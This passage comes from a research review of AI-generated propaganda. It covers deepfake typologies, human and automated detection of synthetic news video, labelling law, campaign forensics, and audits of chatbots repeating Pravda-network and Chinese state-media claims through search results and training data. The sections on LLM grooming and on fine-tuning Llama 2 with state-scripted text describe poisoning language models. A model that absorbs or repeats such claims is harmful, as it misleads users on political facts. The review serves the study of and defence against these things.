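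Defenders in both places had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes but saw relatively few. The researchers sorted portrayals of politicians by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was promotional or derogatory.

| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fake": a cloned voice of a candidate singing | "Auth fake": a speech dubbed into other languages with the candidate's approval |
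| Derogatory | "Deep roast": a TikTok filter that turned users into an angry Taiwanese candidate | "Deepfake": a US congressman's speech altered to change what he said |

Indian creators often chose to make obvious fakes. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said of one image, "We purposefully made it more cartoony", and argued that supporters got the message anyway. Obvious fakes also carried less risk. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI company, began adding a visible watermark after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national outcry. Balram Vishwakarma, who runs a marketing firm and a popular Instagram page, said that nobody in his small industry would hire him again if he were caught doing something shady.

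Such fears don't restrain an anonymous account or a foreign government. That may explain why Zvezda could copy the obvious style for its satire while covert Russian operators went on hiding theirs. Indian fact-checkers saw fewer voice clones made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, after it introduced a fee of about $1 a month. Traceability seems to matter more than price, since paying even this small fee linked users to an identifiable account.

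Synthetic newsreaders don't fit neatly into the table because an invented presenter neither praises nor mocks a real politician. The researchers classed the AI newsreaders that spread on YouTube before Taiwan's election as "AIPasta", their term for using AI to publish many variations of the same message. Taiwan's defenders worried less about any single lie than about this repetition, which can crowd out other subjects. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests overwhelms a website.

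The interviews are good evidence of how creators think about risk, but weaker evidence of how common deception was. People who agree to talk to researchers, in some cases under their own names, are unlikely to describe their most dishonest work. The study included no creators in Taiwan, where much of the suspected manipulation came from abroad. It also didn't measure persuasion, so Shrivastav's confidence that the cartoon worked is a professional opinion.

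### Trust in genuine news

Synthetic news might do harm even if nobody believes it, by making people doubt genuine reports. Trust in news fell to 37% in the 2026 *Digital News Report*, the lowest since 2015, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). The timing seems to fit this concern, but politics, the quality of journalism and the shift to social media and video networks, which overtook news organisations' own websites and apps as a source of news in the same edition, could also have lowered trust. A yearly average can't separate these causes, and most of the state-linked fakes identified so far reached too few people to move a global figure much.

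The experiment on late disclosure is better evidence that deception damages trust, since people trusted a source less once they learned that it had concealed its use of AI. However, it measured trust only in the source that had misled them. The larger fear is that people will also lose trust in innocent outlets, for example that someone fooled by the fake France 24 bulletin will then doubt a real one.

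However, the experiment found no significant harm from AI bylines shown at the start, and Breviglieri and colleagues found that people trusted AI and human presenters similarly. Openly using AI therefore need not make people trust a news item less. Neither result rules out that people who repeatedly see fakes gradually lose trust.

Warnings about fakes may also lower trust, and they probably reach more people than most fakes do. Daepp and colleagues interviewed defenders who had prepared the public for far more deepfakes than they later saw. Such warnings help propagandists if they make people doubt everything equally. But if people instead doubt anonymous clips and turn to broadcasters with a good record, genuine news could gain viewers even while trust in "the news" falls.

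An experiment could distinguish between these outcomes. Researchers would show one group a fake bulletin and then reveal the deception, give a second group only a general warning about fakes, and leave a third group alone. Over the following months, they would measure how much each group trusted and used the imitated broadcaster and an unrelated one.

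## How well synthetic propaganda can be detected

People may notice for themselves that a presenter is artificial, or they may learn it from detection software or a label. Investigators may also expose the accounts that posted the video, often without needing to know whether it is synthetic.

### What viewers notice

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could recognise AI-generated clips that resemble news footage. Each five-second clip showed one person talking in a studio interview, at an official event or straight to the camera. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched without sound. They recognised 52.6% of the AI-generated clips as fake, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, which consist largely of altered or animated faces.

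The volunteers called 52.6% of the artificial clips fake, which the paper describes as barely above chance. That is too pessimistic, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake. If they had seen no difference, the two rates would have been about equal, so the 29-point gap means they noticed something. But for one setting of LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, they called only 25% of the clips fake, so for practical purposes those clips looked real.

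| Test | Clips | AI clips recognised | Real clips called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | One person speaking | 53% | 24% |
| Liang and colleagues | Wars, disasters and other crises | 60% | 23% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | History, film and nature | 57% | 36% |
| Liu and colleagues | Mixed, after simulated reposting | 45% | 33% |

People in the other tests also had some ability to tell the difference, but not much. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 20 reviewers and found 633 artificial clips that fooled all five people who judged them. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) tested 87 people. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists on 22 clips, and the specialists did no better than the students.

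These studies offer little advice on what to look for. Reviewers in the crisis study found commercial models' clips harder to recognise than open-weight models' clips (53% against 69%). Shykula and colleagues' counts show the opposite, with about 65% for commercial models and 41% for open-weight ones. Clips animated from a still image were the easiest to spot in Sarfraz and colleagues' test but among the hardest in Shykula and colleagues'. The particular model seems to matter more than its type, and viewers rarely know which model an operator used.

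Synthetic faces are no easier to detect in still images. Participants in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) classified 54% of portraits correctly, and they needed more than ten seconds per picture to do meaningfully better than guessing. Few people look at a newsreader's face for that long while scrolling.

Most of these tests didn't measure how well people detect synthetic voices, because the clips had no sound. A wrong stress or a mispronounced place name could expose a presenter who looks real, and a good voice clone could make a slightly stiff face more believable. The tests also removed the context. Someone who doubts a France 24 clip can check whether France 24 published it, which is probably a better use of time than examining the presenter's face.

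### Automated detectors

Some detectors measure faint patterns that a generator leaves in the pixels, some look for unnatural changes between frames, and some use a language model that can interpret images to judge whether a scene is plausible. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

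Detectors that scored well on older collections have not done as well on the output of current generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. One scored 94.3% on a recent collection of face swaps and talking heads but 49.8% on the new clips, where the best detector scored 69.7%. In the crisis study, seven detectors had scored between 68% and 99% in earlier tests, but they averaged between 44% and 57% on each generator.

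Detectors had similar trouble before the current generators existed. On deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost about half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

Social media also makes detection harder because platforms compress videos to save space, which removes some of the fine detail that detectors rely on. Liu and colleagues simulated this compression with settings measured on six services, including TikTok, WhatsApp and X. The detector WaveRep scored 93% on the uncompressed clips but fell to near chance within five rounds of compression. Another detector, D3, stayed at about 69% throughout, but at its normal setting it wrongly flagged 44% of real videos. Ordinary camera faults, such as a lens repeatedly refocusing, made its false alarms much more common.

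A video uploaded just once, directly to YouTube, would lose less detail than most of Liu and colleagues' clips. Platforms can also scan an uploaded file before compressing it, so they may detect synthetic video more reliably than an outside investigator who downloads a copy.

News graphics also make fakes harder to detect. When Liang and colleagues added a synthetic news badge to clips they had already compressed, the average share of fakes caught by five detector set-ups fell from 30% to 14%. These detectors used language models trained to recognise AI video. They seem to have treated the badge as a sign of authenticity, although any fake bulletin is likely to have one. When the clips lost further quality, the detectors caught 1.4% of the fakes.

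Some detectors relied on cues other than the pictures. Two versions of a detector called Skyra were right about 69% of the time when they received each frame with its time in seconds. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, accuracy fell to about 55%. In the data released with Skyra, clips ending at exactly five seconds were more likely to be fake, so the detector had probably learned to use clip length as a cue.

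Newer training data helps, though unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from a single open-weight model. Its AUC rose to at least 93% for three commercial models absent from its training data, but stayed at about 70% for a fourth, Kling 3.0. Training the detector on another model's clips made it slightly worse on average.

Cloned presenters may be easier to detect than invented ones. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) describes a detector that learns how a particular person's expressions go with their speech. It averaged 94% AUC on clips of three well-known people made with OpenAI's Sora 2, where earlier methods failed. It also worked well on compressed video, though three people is a small sample. A broadcaster has hours of footage of its newsreaders from which to build such a detector, but there is no genuine footage of an invented presenter to learn from.

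### What a 1% error rate does to a platform

Even a good detector can be almost useless on a large platform, because nearly all the videos it checks are genuine. If b is the share of videos that are fake, t the share of fakes the detector catches and f the share of other videos it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are correct = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose users upload 10 million videos a day, of which 10,000 (0.1%) are synthetic propaganda. The best of the 18 detectors in Liu and colleagues' study caught 14.1% of fakes when set to flag 1% of real videos. At that setting, it would catch 1,410 of the 10,000 fakes and wrongly flag 99,900 other videos. A moderator who spent one minute on each flagged video would need about 1,700 hours to check one day's flags.

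| Fakes caught | Other videos wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | 1% | 1,410 | 99,900 | 1.4% |
| 100% | 1% | 10,000 | 99,900 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 999 | 90% |

Even a detector that caught every fake would raise ten false alarms for each correct flag. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but no detector in these tests comes close to the performance in the last two rows.

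Even a perfect detector of AI video would also flag harmless videos. If a day's uploads included 10,000 AI propaganda videos and 500,000 harmless AI cartoons and advertisements, it would flag all 510,000, and only about 2% of them would be propaganda.

A narrower search gives better results. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* estimated that 25% of TikTok posts on the public-interest topics it studied were misleading, weighted by how many people saw them, and that 24% of the misleading posts contained AI-generated images or video. Misleading posts with AI-generated content would then make up about 6% of posts on those topics, and at this rate nearly half of the same detector's flags would be correct.

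A newsroom is in a better position still. If it received 100 suspicious clips and half were fake, the detector would flag about seven fakes and probably no more than one genuine clip. However, 43 of the roughly 92 clips it did not flag would be fake. An editor could take a flag seriously but should not assume that an unflagged clip is genuine.

### Labels and watermarks

Platforms do not have to guess whether a video is synthetic if the company that makes it records the use of AI at the start. One method attaches information to the file, including which tool made it. The main standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), uses a digital signature so that a platform can check whether anyone has altered the record. The platform then shows users a provenance label. It cannot read the record if the record is lost as the file passes between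 services.

A generator builds a watermark into the content itself, making small changes to the pixels or sound that people can't perceive but matching software can detect. The watermark usually survives more handling than attached information does, though it doesn't survive everything. Meta has said that its watermark should withstand common edits but can be lost in some cases, according to EBU Spotlight. For text, the generator can create a statistical pattern by slightly favouring certain words. Anthropic was the first major AI company to add such watermarks to comply with European law, according to Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*. The pattern is easier to detect in a long article than in a tweet because there is much more text.

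Platforms often fail to label AI-generated posts even when nobody tries to disguise them. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 such posts on five platforms in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, according to Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved since the first test.

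Some of the failures began with the AI companies. Meta, for example, did not seem to attach C2PA information to its own tool's output. Better coordination can help, since LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

YouTube's figure may be out of date, because the platform has since begun to label AI videos that creators don't disclose. The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026) notes that a label doesn't reduce how often YouTube recommends a video or stop the video from earning money. A channel funded by advertising therefore loses little from being labeled unless viewers leave.

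Indicator's test used cooperative mainstream tools, while Science Feedback looked at misleading posts already circulating in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia in October 2025. Only 16.5% of the posts with AI-generated images or video had a visible label. None of the 26 YouTube channels DFRLab studied disclosed their synthetic presenters or narration. The only AI notice DFRLab found was YouTube's standard label for automatic dubbing.

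### Legal duties in the European Union and China

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. People and organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes and AI-written text on matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Videos published before August do not need labels, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026).

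The law defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, places, organisations or events and would falsely seem authentic. That clearly covers a cloned journalist. An invented newsreader on an invented channel is a harder case, although a bulletin about a fake coup in France might count because of the place and events it depicts. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* describes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. A website posing as a newspaper could easily claim to meet both conditions.

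California introduced its own transparency rules on the same day in August, including a requirement that large providers offer the public a tool for checking whether their systems made an item. Compliance was patchy at first. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies, among them the avatar makers HeyGen and Synthesia. Seven appeared to have no such tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised all of the company's own images.

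China's rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and labels hidden in the file, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). A video needs a prominent notice, for example on its opening screen, and the hidden label includes the provider's name or code and an identification number for the item, according to Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*. People who post AI content must also declare it, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). In April 2026, the regulator proposed further rules for commercial uses of "digital virtual humans", such as advertising, according to Mondaq.

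A senior official at the regulator says labelling should make it possible to tell who generated an item and where it came from, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. The same information could help investigators abroad identify the tool used to make a covert video, if the label stays attached and foreign platforms read it. It could also help the police find a critic who uses an avatar to stay anonymous.

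These laws will mostly affect companies that regulators can fine, such as Synthesia or a European broadcaster. Regulators have little power over a contractor in Moscow who runs an open-weight model. As legitimate producers get better at labelling their work, an unlabelled fake may become more convincing to viewers who assume that everything artificial has a label.

### How behaviour exposes a campaign

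Investigators can look at who posted a video, when, and alongside what, instead of trying to determine whether it is synthetic. The Trolling Stone campaign in Argentina, for example, used six fake news pages that were all registered on Facebook on 14 and 15 October 2025. Facebook showed the administrators' locations for four of the pages, and OpenAI found that these were in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, although one of the pages gave an editorial address in Argentina.

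If six unrelated pages had each registered on a random day of the year, the chance of all six falling within the same two days would be about one in 100 billion. Such a coincidence is more likely in practice, because an election or a trial can prompt many people to start pages in the same week, and because investigators look through a great many pages before they find a pattern. Several such coincidences together are still much stronger evidence than a detector's score for one video, and they would be just as strong if human actors had presented every item.

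DFRLab connected the 26 channels it studied in a similar way. Several had opened in waves in spring and summer 2025, and many had names containing words such as "news", "report" or "fact". Two channels, Sila Slova360 and Glavnoye Seichas, used identical thumbnails and published near-identical videos. Eight channels also paused simultaneously, which automatic posting software or a single manager could explain whether the presenters were human or synthetic.

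Some clues come from AI, such as leftover chatbot text or garbled lettering on a channel's banner. A reused avatar can connect two campaigns, and a stock avatar led researchers from Wolf News to Synthesia. Investigators rely on the repetition in these cases, so a human actor who appeared on two supposedly unrelated channels would connect them just as well.

Behavioural evidence can also mislead, because legitimate publishers sometimes look coordinated. Local stations owned by one company share scripts, news sites republish agency copy, and members of a diaspora run pages about their home country from abroad. It is hard to measure how often investigators err, because there is no large collection of campaigns with known answers to test them on. Behaviour is also better evidence of coordination than of motive. Researchers suspected a political aim behind the Alberta separatist channels, but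 journalists later concluded that the motive was money.

### Clues that AI removes and records that it creates

AI weakens two of the most useful traditional clues, copied text and language errors. Investigators can no longer count on searching for a sentence and finding it on dozens of accounts, or on foreign-sounding grammar to suggest where an operator comes from.

Some traces survive rewriting, such as the quotations and pictures that linked DCWeekly's articles to their sources. Accounts that post the same argument with the same link within minutes of each other are still suspicious, even if their wording differs. Comparing meaning takes more work than comparing text, but software can now do much of it.

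An operator who uses a commercial chatbot leaves the provider a record of work that used to happen in private. OpenAI banned accounts that had written English emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, offering American officials and policy analysts paid consultations. This looked more like an attempt to recruit informants than propaganda, but it shows what a provider can see. The targets would have seen only an English email, while OpenAI could see that the users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China, not the traditional ones typical of Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours.

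A provider can also connect posts that seem independent. The comments on a Trolling Stone article appeared to show several people agreeing, but OpenAI could see that the ChatGPT accounts behind them belonged to one network. OpenAI also had one operator's instructions to a colleague on making fake accounts look convincing, which no analysis of the comments could have revealed.

Once an operator downloads an open-weight model, the prompts and drafts stay on the operator's own computer. The model's developer has no record of them to share with platforms, and it cannot ban the user or ensure that the output has a watermark. Because switching models adds so little to the cost of a post, closer monitoring by commercial providers may push careful operators to open-weight models.

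Using a local model removes the evidence of how an operator made the content, but someone still has to publish it, and the platform keeps its own records of registrations, logins and posts. Most of the evidence of distribution therefore remains, such as six pages opening within two days.

### Whether content and campaigns have become harder to find

Viewers and detectors are both worse at recognising synthetic clips from current generators than older kinds of fakes, and labels cover too little of the material to make up for this. Retraining detectors and building ones for specific people could restore some of the lost accuracy, especially for well-known journalists.

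Detection of campaigns does not show the same decline. Platforms removed a much larger share of fake-engagement accounts in the NATO centre's latest test than in its 2024 test, and X removed far more of Operation Overload's posts in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first. Commercial engagement sellers and one unusually conspicuous Russian campaign may not be typical, but each comparison measures the same kind of activity at two dates, unlike most evidence on campaigns.

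The ability to detect synthetic content and the ability to detect campaigns have therefore probably moved in different directions, at least for operators who need many accounts or use commercial AI. The evidence is weakest for small campaigns that use local models and a few well-kept accounts. If more operators adopt these methods, AI companies will expose fewer campaigns, and outsiders could easily mistake this for a fall in propaganda.

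## Whether mass-produced propaganda reaches people through chatbots

A web page that almost nobody visits can still influence people if a chatbot uses it to answer their questions. An operator who published enough pages might not need followers or advertising. The argument that producing more propaganda doesn't increase demand for it would not apply either, because people would encounter the propaganda while asking ordinary questions.

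Propaganda can get into a chatbot's answers by two routes. Developers train large language models (LLMs) on huge collections of web pages, and a model may absorb claims and a point of view from any propaganda among them. New text has no effect by this route until the developer trains a new model, and users cannot see which pages shaped an answer. Most chatbots can also search the web and base an answer on what they find, usually with links. A new article can affect these answers as soon as a search engine lists it. Researchers call deliberate attempts to exploit either route "LLM grooming".

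### The Pravda network

Most of the concern is about the Pravda network. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) links the network's several hundred news portals to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. NewsGuard's March 2025 report counted 150 domains aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes over 3.6 million articles a year and thought the true figure was probably higher, according to The Daily Declaration (2025).

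Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network gathers these articles from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and others. The network then translates them in bulk. Nobody has published an exact breakdown, but this description suggests that nearly everything is copied or translated and little or nothing is newly generated. Programs could copy and translate news before the current language models existed, so we can't infer much from the network's size about what generative AI has changed.

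Few people seem to read the Pravda network's articles. The Decoder cites data from the traffic analyst Similarweb showing that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. If all 150 domains had 1,000 a day, the network would get about 15 visitors for each new article.

The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was apparently meant for chatbots and not for human readers. The Atlantic Council suggests evading sanctions on Russian news outlets as another likely purpose. A network that copies everything would serve either aim. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, was describing an ambition when he told Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

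Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, the Moscow firm behind Doppelganger, are better evidence of intention, though not of effect. According to InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents, the firm planned Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots. It built at least three of the reference sites, which a hosting company later blocked. The firm planned to have about 200,000 pages in a German project. Writing them all with the cheap OpenAI model used in the earlier cost estimates would cost about $150, assuming 1,500 tokens per page.

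### How the questions shape the results

In the best-known audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. They debunked them in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%, according to The Decoder.

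Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, each four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

How often the chatbots cited Pravda depended heavily on the question. Three of the 13 questions concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. Another five questions came from NewsGuard's report, and 14 of the 160 answers to them (9%) cited it. The other five closely matched obscure details in Pravda articles, for example about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and 20 of the 160 answers to them (13%) cited the network. An audit of the same chatbots on the same day would have found no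 citations of Pravda if it had used only the first three questions.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute this pattern to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for such a topic may find only propaganda. They argue that the network has not groomed the models, because Pravda would then turn up in answers to all kinds of questions. The study cannot rule out that the operators hope to fill such gaps, but a network aiming for them would presumably concentrate on neglected topics, and this one copies everything.

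Topic alone can't explain the difference between 5% and 33%. Even if all 21 supporting answers had been replies to NewsGuard's five questions, they would make up only 13% of the answers to those questions. Wording probably explains part of the rest. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes a ban that never happened, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelensky had banned it. Six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots were also missing from the later study. By then, NewsGuard's report had put corrections online, which may have helped to fill the information gaps. The Truth Social question led to no Pravda citations, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

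In *Talking points*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) measured the effect of wording more directly. The test used a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" question on each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine. The malicious questions demanded material to support a fixed opinion, such as a list of war crimes committed by Ukrainians. Four chatbots answered every question in five languages, for a total of 300 answers. They cited sources that the institute attributes to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones. The headline figure of 18% is the average of the three, so a different mix of questions would have changed it. Only two links in the test led to the Pravda network.

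Two audits from 2026 concentrated on claims that few reliable sources discuss. The UK think tank Demos took 50 such claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the EU and United States have sanctioned. One was that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of answers from five models served the foundation's purposes by endorsing a claim or treating it as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without warning about the source, and 52% rejected the claim in some way. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, not ChatGPT.

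*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), found that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a false or contested claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. GDI chose only questions that fell into known data voids. One concerned the capture of a Ukrainian village called Volnoye, which Russian state media had reported but GDI says did not happen. Asked about it eight times, Mistral's model sometimes confirmed the capture, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, and at least once replied that there was no evidence for it.

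### Citation and endorsement

A chatbot can cite a propaganda site to debunk it, or repeat a false claim without citing a source. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, citing Pravda and supporting false claims were mostly problems with different chatbots. Nearly all 34 Pravda citations came from Copilot, which cited the network in almost a third of its 104 answers, while Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About ten others presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the site more credit than it deserves without endorsing it.

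*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, asked chatbots about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending every question with "Cite your sources". It found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers, counting only citations. FDD includes Al Jazeera in that category because Qatar funds it, and Al Jazeera was by far the most cited outlet on the list. The figure would be much lower if Al Jazeera were treated as a normal news organisation. Still, the Pravda network and the Russian news agency TASS appeared in citations for 20% of neutral questions about Ukraine. When asked for the latest casualty figures, Claude cited Pravda, which did not appear in Google's first 100 results for the same question.

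GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim and then cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers.

Removing the sources may not correct the answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers for which its search returned a listed site fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the claim as before (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). The sample is small, but if the result holds, either other websites were carrying the same claims or the model was agreeing for reasons unrelated to the listed sites.

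In NewsGuard's newest test, run with the American broadcaster NPR, six popular chatbots answered a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they debunked the claims outright about three-quarters of the time. NPR did not count late caveats as debunking. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

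| Audit | Questions | Answers from | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | Ten chatbots | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13, from well known to obscure | Four chatbots | Supporting the claim; citing Pravda | 5%; 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | Five topics, three wordings | Four chatbots | Citing Russian state-attributed sources | 18% |
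| FDD, late 2025 | About 180 on three conflicts | Three chatbots | Citing any "state-aligned" outlet | 57% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one fake organisation | Five models | Serving the operation's purposes | 16.6% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 false stories, two wordings | Six chatbots | Failing to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Known data voids | Two models | Presenting the claim as true | 20% and 34% |

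The two NewsGuard tests suggest that chatbots have improved, since the share of debunked claims rose from 48% to about 75%. But the stories and chatbots tested also changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

NPR's test is the only one of these to compare chatbots systematically with what people would otherwise use. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, and mostly cited state-linked sites at similar rates. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot therefore probably reduces a person's exposure to these claims, but reading only the AI summary may increase it.

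### State media in training data

The best evidence on whether propaganda enters chatbots' training data concerns established state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for articles that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) shared long passages with such articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had been copied to other sites.

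Companies don't disclose what they train their models on, so the researchers tested commercial models for traces of state media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often, which suggests that they had seen the state media text in training.

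Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2, an open-weight model. In almost 80% of cases, the version trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democracy. Llama 2 had originally been trained on little Chinese text, so a commercial model would probably change less.

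Commercial models showed the pattern this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same political questions, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time, and found no difference on questions about other subjects. Across 37 countries that each have a language spoken mainly there, models' answers in that language tended to be more pro-government where the press was less free. Good Authority reports the same pattern for the much newer GPT-5.5.

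The comparison between countries is a correlation, and people who write in a country's language may simply think better of its government. Censorship also contributes by removing criticism, and the researchers count this as part of the state's influence. They believe the effect has so far been indirect and unintentional, with outlets such as *People's Daily* affecting chatbots without planning to.

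Language seems to matter less when a chatbot searches the web. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, Russian state sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers in Spanish and Italian and nine of 60 in French and German. The Spanish and Italian questions mostly led to sources in English. In a NewsGuard audit of false claims favourable to China, DeepSeek repeated the claims in 50% of answers in Mandarin and 30% in English, but ChatGPT and Gemini did worse in English.

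Developers can remove some of this material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose makers, apparently the first to do so, filtered out Russian state propaganda. They argue that Russian text on some topics, such as LGBT rights, mostly reflects the state's view because the law punishes expressing any other.

### What volume buys

Chatbots come closer than any other channel to letting an operator gain reach through volume alone, but volume mainly gives the operator more chances to be the only source on a subject. More copies of a claim add little once reliable outlets have covered it. The Foundation to Battle Injustice got favourable treatment in one in six answers with claims from ten articles, although other sites repeated them. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts 437 distinct links to the foundation's material in the answers. The Pravda network, with millions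 of articles, got two links in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test.

Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, also reports that 98% of the operation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and sees this as part of a deliberate design. Many ordinary websites allow this too, but FDD cites a study in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their articles. Propaganda may therefore benefit as much from news sites blocking AI systems as from its own volume.

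An operator can create a data void by inventing an event, since no reliable outlet will have covered it, but someone then has to ask a chatbot about it. Someone who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery has already met the false claim elsewhere, so the chatbot is confirming or correcting the story rather than introducing it. Neutral questions, such as the one about casualty figures, are the ones that test whether chatbots bring propaganda to new people. For those questions, the evidence is mostly about which sources chatbots cite, and few people in the Reuters Institute's survey regularly clicked through to sources.

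Audits measure how often chatbots endorse false claims when asked about topics that propaganda sites cover and reliable sources mostly don't. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often real users ask such questions, though Google called NPR's questions "rare". Suppose a chatbot answers a billion questions a day and endorses the false claim in 20% of these cases. If one question in 100,000 is of this kind, 2,000 people a day get a false answer, which is more than visited the Pravda site that Similarweb measured. If one in ten million is, 20 people do.

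Propaganda's share of the training text in a language probably matters more than the total number of articles. If the Pravda network spread 3.6 million articles a year evenly over 40 languages, each language would get 90,000, a negligible share of the English text. In a language with only five million training documents, 90,000 articles would be 1.8% of the text, slightly more than the share of state-scripted text in the Chinese collection. Developers usually delete near-duplicates, which would remove many of the articles, and no study has shown that Pravda has changed a model in this way.

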